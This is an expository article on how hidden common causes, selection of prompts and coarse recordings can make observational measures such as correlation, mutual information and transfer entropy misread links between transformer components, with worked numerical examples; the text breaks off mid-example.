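# Confounding in observational analyses of neural network components

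## Neural network components, recorded activations and causes

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them statistically dependent whether or not either one affects the other. In a neural network, the variables are activations, the numbers that parts of the network compute on each input. The activations of two parts may rise and fall together across many sentences because both parts respond to French words, for example. Someone who has only the recorded activations can easily conclude, wrongly, that one part affects the other.

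Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal computations produce its outputs, are the most exposed to errors from confounding. Much of their evidence comes from observational analysis, in which they run the network unaltered, record what its parts compute, and look for statistical relations in the recordings. They can also intervene by setting a part to a chosen value and running the rest of the network from there. How well a recorded relation supports a causal claim without an intervention depends on how the network is built and what "cause" means.

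### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, the embedding. From there on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the plainest account of it: the stream is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. It does no processing of its own. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input (the usual word is "reading"), computes something, and adds the result back ("writing"). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer n as

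hₙ = h₀ + Σₖ (attentionₖ + MLPₖ),

where h₀ is the embedding and the sum runs over layers 1 to n. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.

The attention term is a sum over several parallel attention heads. Each head moves information between positions. At each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer usually comes next and works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

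Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a later layer can in principle read what any earlier layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues describe this connection using "virtual weights", the product of the matrix by which the earlier layer writes and the matrix by which the later one reads. Often the layers don't interact in practice. An attention head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. A trained network therefore probably contains far fewer influences than its wiring diagram permits, and the diagram doesn't show which ones are real.

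Layers run in a fixed sequence, so within a single run a later component cannot affect an earlier one, and heads in the same layer cannot affect each other. When a model generates text, its output becomes new input, so a late layer can influence early layers at the next token. An epidemiologist who finds a correlation has to ask whether the supposed effect is really the cause. Within one run of a transformer, the order of the layers mostly rules this out, but two components can still be correlated because of a common cause.

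### Components, links and circuits

A component is a part of a network that researchers treat as one unit, such as a neuron, an attention head or an MLP layer. Its activation is the value or vector it computes on a given input. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, define "component" in nearly the same way and add that the choice of component determines how fine-grained an analysis is. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use the term mainly for neurons and heads, and acknowledge that this usage is imprecise.

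*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a component as a place where computation happens and a feature as a variable that the activations represent, and it treats a researcher's list of features as a set of hypotheses. The distinction matters when working with recorded activations because many neurons and heads are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron's activation can therefore be high on two inputs for different reasons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives this as a reason for caution about any circuit whose parts are whole neurons or heads.

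A link, or edge, is a claimed direct influence of one component's output on another component. A circuit is a set of components and links that together account for some behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph whose edges represent information flow, which leaves open how to establish that information flows. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a stricter definition, in which the variables in the subgraph must suffice, under specified interventions, to reproduce the behaviour. Because interventions are part of this definition, correlation alone is not enough to identify a circuit.

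The best-known circuit involves two attention heads. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C, since C followed B last time. Barez and colleagues describe how a two-layer transformer without MLP layers does this. A "previous-token head" in the first layer adds to each position information about the token before it, so the position of C now contains information about B. An "induction head" in the second layer, working at the final B, can use that information to attend to C and raise its probability. If the second head depends on the first in this way, changing what the previous-token head writes will make the induction head attend somewhere else.

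A mechanism is the chain of causal influences by which components produce an output. The literature on causality uses the word in this sense, as Mueller and colleagues point out, but interpretability researchers often use it more loosely, for any account of how a network does what it does. The looser use can mislead, because an account based only on recorded activations can still sound causal.

### Observing a value and setting it

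Component A causes the activation of component B if setting A alone to another value, and letting the rest of the network run from there, would change B's value on at least some inputs. Mueller and colleagues trace this reading to the philosopher David Lewis, who held in 1973 that one event depends causally on another when the first would occur if the second did, and would not occur if the second did not. They treat the network's computation graph as a complete causal graph, in which every component is a node between input and output. A may influence B directly, through a link, or indirectly, through components in between.

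Neural networks suit this definition unusually well because a researcher can overwrite a single activation, leave everything before it unchanged, and rerun the network. A doctor cannot change a patient's blood pressure without changing something else too.

The notation for the distinction comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(B = b | A = a) is the probability that B equals b given that A was observed to equal a. P(B = b | do(A = a)) is the probability that B equals b when someone sets A to a. In an ordinary network the input determines every activation, so both probabilities are taken over inputs. The first is the fraction of inputs with B = b among those on which A happened to equal a. The second is the fraction of all inputs on which B = b when the network is run with A forced to a. *Causality, mediation and time* describes the intervention as Pearl's "surgery", which cuts the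 arrows that lead into A and changes nothing else in the system.

*Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives an example of a variable that predicts an outcome without causing it. Stained fingers predict lung cancer because they indicate smoking, but cleaning them would not change the risk. So P(cancer | stained) differs from P(cancer | unstained), while P(cancer | do(stained)) and P(cancer | do(unstained)) are equal.

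Smoking plays the part of Z in the following graph, in which arrows stand for causal influence:

A ← Z → B

There is no arrow between A and B. Observing A nevertheless gives information about Z, and through Z about B:

P(b | a) = Σ P(b | z) P(z | a), summed over the values z of Z.

Setting A cuts the arrow from Z to A. The value of A then carries no information about Z, and the ordinary probability of z takes the place of P(z | a):

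P(b | do(a)) = Σ P(b | z) P(z) = P(b).

Only the first expression varies with a. Z is the confounder, and it is unobserved if the analysis does not include it. A can still have a real effect on B when Z is present, and *Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models* accordingly describes a dependence as "at least partly" due to the common parent. The recorded relation then combines A's effect on B with the influence of Z, so its size is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

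### Association, intervention, counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest is association, which covers questions one can answer from the data alone. The next is intervention, which covers questions about the effects of an action, such as doubling a price. The highest is counterfactuals, which covers questions about how a case would have gone had something been different. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so adding more data from a lower level is not enough.

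Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the scheme to interpretability, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the running example. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, that association supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they have an effect on refusal under the conditions tested, but the layer may not be the only mechanism that produces it. A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it complied.

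Counterfactuals are arguably easier to establish in a network than in medicine, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered but cannot return a patient to the same starting point and try a different treatment. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, holding that the answer still requires a model of what stays fixed during the change. For hidden common causes, the step that matters is the earlier one, from association to intervention. Joshi and colleagues state unequivocally that a correlation between A and B is as consistent with a confounder as with A causing B, and that interventional evidence can distinguish the two.

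In a pilot study, they also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, comparing what each procedure could establish with what the wording asserted. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This figure depends on their decision to map verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto Pearl's levels. They describe the gaps as potential and attribute them to the field's young vocabulary. The result is only weak evidence about how many findings are false, but it is fairly good evidence that readers cannot tell from a claim's verb what kind of experiment was done.

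### Dependence in bits

Correlation measures how closely two numbers follow a straight line. Information theory supplies measures that pick up any kind of dependence, and these are common in work on activations. They start from entropy:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, before one observes its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

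Mutual information compares the uncertainty about B before and after one learns A:

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B | A).

The mutual information I(A;B) measures, in bits, how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if and only if A and B are independent, and it is 1 bit when both are copies of the same fair coin flip. Because I(A;B) equals I(B;A), mutual information doesn't show the direction of influence between A and B. Researchers who assign a direction base it on other information, usually the order of the layers.

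Conditional mutual information does the same for someone who already knows a third variable C:

I(A;B | C) = H(B | C) − H(B | A, C).

Conditional mutual information, I(A;B | Z), is the number of bits that A adds about B once Z is known. If A and B both copy a fair binary Z, then I(A;B) is 1 bit and I(A;B | Z) is 0, because Z already determines both. Calculating it requires a record of Z. Transfer entropy, which is used for sequential data, is also a conditional mutual information.

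Real activations are continuous and often have many dimensions, so researchers sort them into bins or use some other estimator, which introduces its own errors. A more basic limit would remain even with perfect estimation, because every probability in these formulas is of the "seeing" kind, with no do(). Barez and colleagues therefore recommend such measures for quantifying how a model encodes information, but add that they do not directly establish causal mechanisms. The same is true of any information-transfer score, meaning any observational measure of how much information one component's activation carries about another's.

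### The appeal of recordings

Researchers often record activations, even though interventions answer the causal question and recordings do not, largely because recording takes less computation. For example, a small transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, has 156 components and 12,090 pairs of components. Each run records all 156 activations, so running the model once on each of 1,000 inputs yields a score for every pair.

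Testing those pairs is much harder. Of them, 792 consist of two heads in the same layer, which leaves 11,298 possible links. Barez and colleagues note that ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, needs a separate run for each link it tests. At that rate, covering every link on the same 1,000 inputs would take more than 11 million runs. Testing single neurons this way would be impractical, because there are about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers if the stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer has the usual four times as many neurons. Joshi and colleagues also mention the human work involved, since someone often has to judge what each intervention did to the output.

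Edge attribution patching, which Barez and colleagues also describe, uses gradients to estimate the effect of intervening on every link from two forward passes and one backward pass. The computation that interventions require is therefore a weaker reason to avoid them than it once was, although the estimate is a first-order approximation and can be inaccurate where the network is strongly nonlinear.

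Recordings also have a legitimate use in generating hypotheses about which signals may matter, which Cirillo and colleagues leave to interventions to test. But a ranked list of 12,090 scores always has pairs at the top, and these look like findings. A high score alone does not show whether A affects B, directly or through other components, or whether something earlier in the network or in the text drives both.

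## Where hidden common causes come from

A confounder inside a network is unobserved if the analysis leaves it out, even though a researcher has the prompt and can save every number the network computes on it. A study of two heads, for example, uses two columns of numbers and perhaps a few more. Any variable without a column is unobserved, even if it would have been easy to record, and so is a variable whose column holds only a rough version of it.

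Causal sufficiency is a term from causal discovery, the field that tries to infer cause and effect from data. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) defines it as the absence of unobserved confounders, including any that act only through other unobserved variables. If X and Y are dependent and sufficiency holds, then X causes Y or Y causes X, but if sufficiency fails, they may only share a cause. Because a transformer's layers run in a fixed order, an analyst who assumes sufficiency will read any dependence between two components as an effect of the earlier one on the later one.

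Recording more variables does not easily restore causal sufficiency. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, attributes part of the recorded relation between an activation and the model's answer to hidden properties of the input, such as overlapping wording and visual ambiguity. It describes these properties as neither directly measurable nor finite-dimensional. That seems too strong for text, since a prompt is a finite string that fixes every activation in an ordinary network. But each prompt therefore yields only one value of A and one of B, so an analyst who holds the whole prompt constant has nothing to compare. In practice, analysts describe prompts by a few properties and leave the rest unobserved.

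### Properties of the prompt

The simplest common cause is a feature of the prompt that affects both components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the second "John", one group of attention heads, the Duplicate Token Heads, attends to the first "John", and another, the Induction Heads, attends to the word just after the first "John". Both groups feed into the later S-Inhibition Heads, and the circuit has no link between the two groups. Their outputs should still vary together, because moving the first "John" elsewhere in the sentence changes both.

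Wang and colleagues tested what information these outputs carry by replacing them with outputs from other sentences. When the replacements carried a different position for the first "John", the model's preference for "Mary" fell at least 88% as much as it did when the S-Inhibition Heads themselves were altered. When the replacements came from sentences with a different name in the same position, the change was less than 8% as large as that drop. The shared feature that matters for this task is therefore mostly the position of the earlier name.

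A feature of the input can make the activity of two components correlate only if it varies across the data set. Every sentence in the main data set of Wang and colleagues repeats a name, so repetition cannot make two attention heads correlate there. They also built comparison sentences with three different names. If an analyst mixed the two sets, repetition would vary and become a common cause of activity in every head that detects it.

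This kind of confounding is often attributed to the residual stream. Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy*, part of an online catalogue of methods for checking claims about circuits, notes that two heads may correlate because both read the same stream position. Its companion, *C07 — Granger Causality*, says that common inputs from the stream can confound predictive scores. The common cause is whatever the prompt and the earlier layers put at that position, rather than the position itself.

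A and B need not read the same feature, however. Suppose A responds to legal vocabulary and B to numbered clauses. Contracts have both and chat messages usually have neither, so the two activations correlate across a mixture of contracts and chats:

A ← vocabulary ← document type → numbering → B

Document type is part of how people produced the text, so it need not correspond to any network component, and even a complete recording of the network could lack a variable for it. More text of the same kind does not help if the two features always vary together. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If every change in the data affects both, a method that learns concepts from those changes will not recover either one separately.

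Co-occurrence can even distort the units that researchers analyse. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct an activation vector as a combination of a few active "latents", each of which researchers hope will stand for one feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this on artificial data with known features, in which feature f₀ was positively correlated with each of f₁ to f₄ and there were no other correlations. When the autoencoder had too few latents active at once, the latents for f₁ to f₄ each included a component of f₀. Two such latents may then correlate even though the features they are meant to track do not. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a related problem arises in text where a model reasons step by step. Reasoning comes with stable verbal cues, and training for few active latents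 favours a latent for the simple cue over one for the reasoning, which varies in many ways. An analyst who labels that latent "reasoning" has mistaken a correlate for the variable of interest.

### Earlier parts of the network

Components outside the analysis can do the same work as a feature of the prompt, through what they add to the residual stream. Suppose that one MLP layer adds s·w to the stream, where w is a fixed direction and s is a number that depends on the prompt. Later, head A reads the stream along a direction u and head B along a direction v:

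A's reading = s(u·w) + other terms

B's reading = s(v·w) + other terms

If the other terms are constant and neither product is zero, the two readings are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively. If the other terms vary independently of s and of each other, the correlation is weaker but not zero. A data set that covers only attention heads does not include s.

The study of GPT-2 small shows how much such a data set can leave out. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP layers, layer normalisation or embeddings. In their initial tests, removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLP layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. This omission doesn't confound their evidence for links, which comes from interventions on heads, but it could confound a purely correlational study of the same heads.

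Layer normalisation is a common cause that is easy to overlook because it seems to add nothing to the stream. Before a layer reads the stream, this step divides the vector by a measure of its spread. Suppose A reads a coordinate that is always 6 before the division and B reads one that is always 4. The divisor is 1 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, where some unrelated coordinates are larger. A then receives 6 when B receives 4, and 3 when B receives 2, so their inputs vary together although neither original coordinate varies.

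Token position also acts as a hidden common cause when researchers pool activations from different places in a text. A head's attention weights at a token sum to 1, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens gives each of them 1/n. If two heads do this on every input, their largest weights fall together as the text gets longer, because both have more tokens to attend to.

### Activations recorded too coarsely

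An attention head computes a row of weights and an output vector at every token, but calculating a correlation between heads requires a single number per head for each input. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) looked for groups of heads that are active together by taking each head's largest attention weight at one chosen token and keeping only whether it was above that head's median over 2,000 inputs. Using the largest weight avoids assuming which token a head should attend to. The median split makes every head "active" on half the inputs, so differences in how often heads are active cannot drive the result. However, the remaining bit only indicates how focused a head is and contains no information about what it attends to or writes.

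Reducing a component's activity to a single number can hide a common cause that is nominally in the data. Suppose an earlier attention head C puts 0.9 of its attention on one of four preceding words, each equally often, and the activations of later components A and B both identify which word it was. A and B then share 2 bits of mutual information, all of it due to C. If the data set records only C's largest attention weight, its column for C contains none of those 2 bits, because the value is 0.9 on every prompt.

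The same summary, a head's largest attention weight, also depends on token position. The chosen tokens in Xu's natural-text data lay between positions 21 and 255, so the largest weight of a head that spread its attention evenly would range from about 0.05 down to 0.004. Any two such heads would exceed their medians on the same inputs, the shorter ones. Xu lists positional bias, shared inputs and routing patterns among the things that can make heads fire together without forming a circuit. Attention weights are also a doubtful guide to what a head contributes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts 2019 experiments by Serrano and Smith in which removing heavily attended tokens often changed little and removing lightly attended ones sometimes caused catastrophic failures.

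*How causal perspectives can inform neuroscience data analysis* (2025) points out that recorded variables that correlate with an unobserved cause can partly stand in for it, so a crude measure of C is often better than none. *seq2cause* (2026) presents a method for finding causal links in sequences of events and treats measurement error as a form of hidden confounding. When noise corrupted 40% of the context in a test, more than 80% of the links the method reported were still real, although it missed more of the true ones.

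That result probably doesn't apply to head C. Noise throughout a sequence blurs everything, including the supposed causes, so it weakens false relations as well as true ones. But an analyst who records A and B in detail and C as a single number blurs only the common cause.

### Pooled templates and expert routing

Researchers often generate test prompts from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for names or places. Suppose components A and B are each active on 20% of the prompts from one template and 80% of those from another, independently of each other within each template. If half the prompts come from each template, both components are active on 34% of prompts, compared with 25% if they were independent overall, and their correlation is 0.36. The template is the common cause, and it becomes hidden when researchers combine the prompts without recording which template each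 came from.

Wang and colleagues faced a version of this problem with their 15 templates. The word at a given position might be a subject in one template and a verb in another, so averaging a head's output over all templates would mix grammatical roles. They therefore replaced a head's output with its average within each template.

A network's computation depends on the template more strongly in some studies than in others. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. On the task with the two names, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found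 that GPT-2's circuits depended on the order of the names, while circuits in the similarly sized Pythia-160M were sensitive to smaller changes of wording.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found much less sensitivity in prompts that ask a model for a rating. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, the circuits' edges overlapped by 75% before and after the instruction was reworded, compared with 65–70% for circuits from two halves of the same data. But that test kept the prompt's field labels, and when these were renamed as well, the overlap in one comparison was 39%.

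These figures make it plausible that wording can switch a whole group of components on or off together. In pooled data, members of such a group would correlate even without links to one another. The figures do not measure confounding directly, because they compare circuits, which come from estimates of causal effect.

The router in a mixture-of-experts model can also be a hidden common cause. These models replace a single MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and the router selects a few of them for each token. The selection changes what enters the residual stream, and so changes the input of every later head that reads from it. Pooling across routes can also conceal a dependence. If A and B always agree on one route and always disagree on another, and both routes and both values are equally common, their overall correlation is zero. Xu suspects that a similar effect explains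 why pooled natural-text data from OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with 64 experts per layer, show no recognisable head groups.

### Dependence created by selecting prompts

Two components can also become dependent without a common cause, through the choice of which prompts to keep. Suppose A and B are independent fair bits, so the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 each occur on a quarter of the prompts. If we keep only the prompts on which A or B equals 1, we remove 00, and each of the other three combinations has probability 1/3.

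In what remains, A equals 1 with probability 2/3, and so does B. Both equal 1 with probability 1/3, where independence would give 4/9. The covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9 and each variance is 2/9, so the correlation is −0.5. For the mutual information, the entropy of B is now 0.918 bits. If A is 0, B must be 1 and no uncertainty remains. If A is 1, which happens two thirds of the time, B is still a fair coin. Hence H(B | A) = 2/3 and

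I(A;B) = 0.918 − 0.667 ≈ 0.25 bits.

Forcing A to 0 on these prompts would not change B. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives a similar everyday example. Earthquakes and burglaries are unrelated, but both set off alarms, so they are negatively correlated among houses where the alarm is ringing. The sign of the correlation depends on which cases the researcher keeps. If the researcher keeps only prompts on which A and B are equal, the correlation is +1.

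*Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) distinguishes dependence from a common cause, which calls for conditioning on that cause, from dependence from a common effect, which calls for not conditioning on that effect. Selecting on a consequence of the common effect is enough to create dependence, as *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) explains. Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly can seem like good practice, but it is this kind of selection because the answer is downstream of many components.

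The harm done by keeping only prompts that a model answers correctly depends partly on how many prompts are discarded. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, so this filter would barely change that data set. OLMo 1B, one of the models Xu studied, got 1% of the synthetic prompts right, so the filter, which Xu did not apply, would keep 20 of 2,000 prompts.

The common practice of studying a neuron through the inputs that activate it most also introduces selection. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cautions that such examples explain a component's activation only correlationally. Pooling the top examples of two neurons is close to selecting inputs by the rule "A or B equals 1", and may make the neurons seem to suppress each other.

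### The network and its input distribution

The joint distribution of two activations depends on the prompts as well as on the network:

P(a, b) = Σ P(x), summed over the prompts x with A(x) = a and B(x) = b.

The weights determine the functions A(x) and B(x), while the input distribution P(x) depends on the prompts the researcher chooses. The correlation or mutual information between A and B therefore depends on both the weights and the prompts, and it can change when the prompts change even if the weights stay the same.

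The way attention heads group together can depend heavily on the input text. Xu grouped the heads of the same models on synthetic text and again on natural text, then compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The scores were between 0.00 and 0.15. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since Wu and colleagues report that even circuits can differ between samples from the same distribution. Still, groupings that agree so little are unlikely to reflect a fixed property of the weights.

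The average effect of a real link between A and B also depends on the choice of prompts. Setting A may have a large average effect on one set of prompts and none on another. But that average is made up of effects on single prompts, and on each prompt the weights determine what happens to B when A changes. A correlation, by contrast, can't be computed from a single prompt, because one prompt supplies only one pair of values.

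## How a common cause raises an information-transfer score

Granger causality and transfer entropy, two measures from the study of time series, depend on direction, unlike mutual information. Both measure how much the past of one process improves predictions of another, on the principle that causes come before effects. Applying them to a transformer means treating the order of the layers as time. A common cause can then raise the score as easily as a real influence can.

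### Prediction from the past

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed a definition of causality that economists could test on recorded series. A series X "Granger-causes" a series Y if the past of X improves predictions of Y beyond what the past of Y already allows. The usual test fits two linear regressions for Y at time t, one using only Y's past and one using the pasts of both series. Granger causality is the logarithm of the ratio of their error variances:

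F(X→Y) = ln [ var(errors from Y's past) / var(errors from both pasts) ].

If X's past doesn't help, the variances are equal and F is 0. If it halves the error variance, F is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Including Y's own past in the prediction removes some misleading relations. For example, two accurate clocks always agree, but each can already be predicted from its own earlier readings, so neither Granger-causes the other.

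Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, made the same comparison with entropy in place of error variance, and called the result transfer entropy:

T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ | Y's past) − H(Yₜ | Y's past, X's past).

The transfer entropy T from X to Y equals the conditional mutual information I(Yₜ; X's past | Y's past), so it doesn't require the relation to be linear. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the Granger causality F equals 2T when all the series are jointly Gaussian and T uses natural logarithms. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses the equivalent form in bits for histories of one step. In that form, T is half the base-2 logarithm of the error variance when predicting Y from its own past, divided by the error variance when X's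 past is added, so T is half a bit if adding X's past halves the error variance.

Schreiber designed transfer entropy to separate information two systems exchange from information they share because of a common history or input. In one test, he simulated a row of 100 units in which each unit influenced only the next. At one strength of influence, the units settled into a fixed alternation. Neighbours then had 1 bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy between them was correctly 0 because nothing new was passing along the row. At every strength he tried, transfer entropy against the direction of influence was consistent with zero.

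Conditioning on Y's past protects only against influences that Y's past already contains. If a new input reaches both systems at every step, Y's past doesn't predict it, but X's past may. In Schreiber's last example, a recording of a sleeping patient with apnea, transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing than from breathing to heart rate. He notes that both signals could be responding to "a common external trigger", and that one can exclude a common driver's influence only if the driver is known. Granger writes in his abstract that series can seem to affect each other instantly partly because analysts have considered too few possible causes. Barnett and colleagues write that one can identify a system's physical causal structure unambiguously only by perturbing the system and observing the consequences.

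### Layers in place of time

In Mechanistic Validity's account of transfer entropy, the source is a component A in some layer, the target is a component B in a later layer, and B's past is its own state one layer earlier:

T(A→B) = H(B | B's earlier state) − H(B | B's earlier state, A).

The catalogue presents this as a way to tell real transmission from mere correlation.

Treating layers as time steps is partly sound, because within one run influence passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Using prompts instead of time points as samples is also defensible. Analysts of time series usually estimate probabilities from one long recording, assuming that the relation between the series stays the same throughout. That assumption fails across transformer layers because each layer has its own weights. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*,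 explain that when a process changes over time, the probabilities at each moment should in general be estimated from many repetitions of the whole process, which are often easy to obtain for artificial systems. For a transformer, the run on each prompt is one repetition.

Repeated runs of a noisy system differ partly because of noise inside the system, and noise that starts in X and later appears in Y is fairly good evidence that X influences Y. An ordinary network has no internal noise, so its activations vary between runs only because the prompts do. An information-transfer score therefore comes entirely from differences between prompts, which are also the source of the hidden common causes.

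B's "earlier state" is harder to defend, because an attention head belongs to one layer and has no state in the layer before. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 of layer 8 is not a later version of head 3 of layer 7. Renumbering the heads in a layer along with their weights would leave the network's computation unchanged, but it would change a score that treated heads with the same number as one process.

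The residual stream is a better candidate because it has a state before each layer. But the stream entering B's layer, at all the positions B can read, completely determines B's activation. Knowing it leaves no uncertainty for A to reduce, so the score is 0 for every A, even one that strongly affects B. Treating token positions as time steps avoids this, because a head has an activation at the previous token. However, a neuron in an MLP layer reads only its own position, so a link from A to that neuron acts within a single token, and a measure based on earlier tokens can miss it.

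If an analyst conditions on nothing, or on some state unrelated to both A and B, transfer entropy becomes

T(A→B) = H(B) − H(B | A) = I(A;B).

Without conditioning on the target's history, transfer entropy reduces to ordinary mutual information, and its direction comes entirely from the layer order. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) warns that analysts who include too little of that history mistake stored information for transferred information. In a transformer, the counterpart of stored information is whatever the residual stream held before component A wrote to it. If a later component B reads a prompt feature that was already in the stream, and A responds to the same feature, the score counts that feature as transfer from A.

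A second entry in the catalogue, Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, uses a different formula that conditions on every other component that could influence B. It also makes a weaker claim about high-scoring links, treating them only as candidates for intervention.

### Two networks with identical scores

Two small networks show how complete the ambiguity can be. In both, Z is a feature present in half the prompts, such as whether the text is in French, and Z, A and B each take the value 0 or 1. Component A is in an early layer and equals Z on 90% of prompts. On the other 10% it has the opposite value, which we can call a flip. The networks differ only in what determines B, a component in a later layer:

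- In the confounded network, B equals Z except for its own 10% chance of a flip, so the graph is A ← Z → B.
- In the genuine network, B equals A except for an 18% chance of a flip, so the graph is Z → A → B.

Each flip depends on a further feature of the prompt, and these features are independent of Z and of one another.

In the confounded network, A and B agree when neither flips or when both do, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In the genuine network they agree whenever B doesn't flip, which also has probability 0.82. Each component equals 1 on half the prompts in both networks, so both have the same joint distribution:

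| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| A = 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The correlation is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. For mutual information, B has 1 bit of entropy, and someone who knows A still faces the uncertainty of an 18% flip, which is 0.68 bits:

I(A;B) = 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits.

Any other score computed from A and B alone must also agree between the networks, because it depends only on this distribution. For example, the best possible predictor of B from A is right 82% of the time in both. More prompts would only estimate the same four numbers more accurately. Setting A would distinguish the networks, because it would change B only in the genuine one.

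A significance test doesn't help either. Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, proved that for a broad class of models the standard likelihood-ratio test for zero transfer entropy uses the estimated transfer entropy itself, multiplied by twice the number of samples. The same construction for mutual information gives the G statistic:

G = 2N × I(A;B), with I in natural-log units.

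If A and B are independent and N is large, G follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of extra parameters needed to describe how B depends on A. Binary components without a history have one degree of freedom, because describing the dependence takes two probabilities of B = 1 (one for each value of A) instead of one. Barnett and Bossomaier's binary example, in which the target has a history of one step, has two degrees of freedom.

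With 1,000 prompts and 0.32 bits (0.222 nats), G is about 444. By chance alone, G would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of samples. An analyst who tested all 11,298 possible links in the 12-layer transformer described earlier, and corrected for the number of tests, would require a G of about 21. The confounded network's G is far above both thresholds, although A has no effect on B.

The test is working as designed, since its null hypothesis is that A and B are independent, which is false in both networks. The stability check in Mechanistic Validity's A07, which keeps a link only if it appears consistently across many random subsamples of the data, also works as designed. It guards against links that arise by chance in sampling, but the dependence between A and B is real, so it would appear in practically every subsample of reasonable size.

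When a common cause is the only connection between two components, they cannot share more information than either shares with the cause. Here A and Z share 0.53 bits, as do B and Z. The score is higher when A and B follow Z more faithfully, and for each level of faithfulness there is a genuine link that would produce the same score:

| Flips in A and in B, confounded network | Flips in B relative to A, genuine network | Agreement | Mutual information | G from 1,000 prompts |
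|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 bits | 1,386 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 0.55 bits | 758 |
| 10% | 18% | 82% | 0.32 bits | 444 |
| 20% | 32% | 68% | 0.10 bits | 133 |
| 30% | 42% | 58% | 0.02 bits | 26 |

In the last row, each component differs from Z on nearly a third of prompts, and G still exceeds the corrected threshold. A high score is also not evidence of a real link, since two good detectors of the same feature will score high whether or not either receives input from the other.

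### A common cause that reaches A first

When a common cause reaches one process before another, a pairwise analysis shows apparent transfer from the process with the shorter delay to the one with the longer delay. Wibral and colleagues call this the common driver effect. Mechanistic Validity's guide to reading transfer entropy treats high transfer in only one direction as genuine flow, and high transfer in both directions as a sign of shared input or confounding. This rule fails when the delays differ, because a common cause can then produce high transfer in only one direction.

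The example networks' numbers work for this case too. Suppose Z is now a series of independent fair coin flips. At each step, A takes the value that Z had one step earlier and B takes the value that Z had two steps earlier, each with its own 10% chance of a flip:

Aₜ follows Zₜ₋₁

Bₜ follows Zₜ₋₂

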